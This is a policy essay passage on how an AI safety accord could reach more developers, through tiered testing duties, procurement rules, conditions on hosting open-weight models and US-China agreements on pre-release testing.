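The simplest way to bring outside developers under the Accord is to let more companies join. Zuckerberg called it one "that the whole industry could come to" (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon could sign with little difficulty, since both already have safety frameworks. Amazon's signature would matter more than it would have in September, because on 1 December it released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which is about six months behind the frontier. Cohere, which has accused the leaders of forming a cartel, might want a vote on the rules first. A Chinese company is unlikely to sign a pledge to an American president, whatever it contains.

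Duties could also vary with the danger. A model far behind the frontier might need only a published safety report, while one that scored above a set threshold on hacking or biology tests would need outside testing. Open-weight models above that threshold would need the strictest test before release, because monitoring them afterwards is impossible. American policy does not yet follow this approach. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover some closed models and reportedly leave out open ones.

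Procurement requirements can get companies such as Mistral, Cohere and Microsoft to follow a standard, because they want government or corporate customers. Such requirements would do little about the programmers who send DeepSeek trillions of tokens a week because its models are cheap.

Conditions on hosting would reach more users. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, which take up 1.5 terabytes when stored at half a byte each. Running it therefore requires at least six data-centre chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will use a hosting company instead of buying such a machine, and that company can monitor requests much as a closed developer does. Moonshot already has a way to require such monitoring. TechInformed reports that the licence for the earlier Kimi K3 makes some hosting businesses sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, which could include safety conditions.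 The requirement does not cover internal use, and a criminal gang with enough money could rent the chips and run the model itself. Cloud providers could make that harder by checking who their customers are.

Only the U.S. and Chinese governments can bind nearly all the leading developers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must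 be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

None of this yet sets a requirement for any developer. A narrow agreement to test models for hacking and biological dangers before anyone publishes their weights would be a realistic start, since both governments have reason to fear attacks on their own infrastructure. It would also be easier to verify than a limit on training, because either government can download published weights and repeat the tests. By then it would be too late to recall a dangerous model, but each government would know whether the other had complied before relying on it for the next release.
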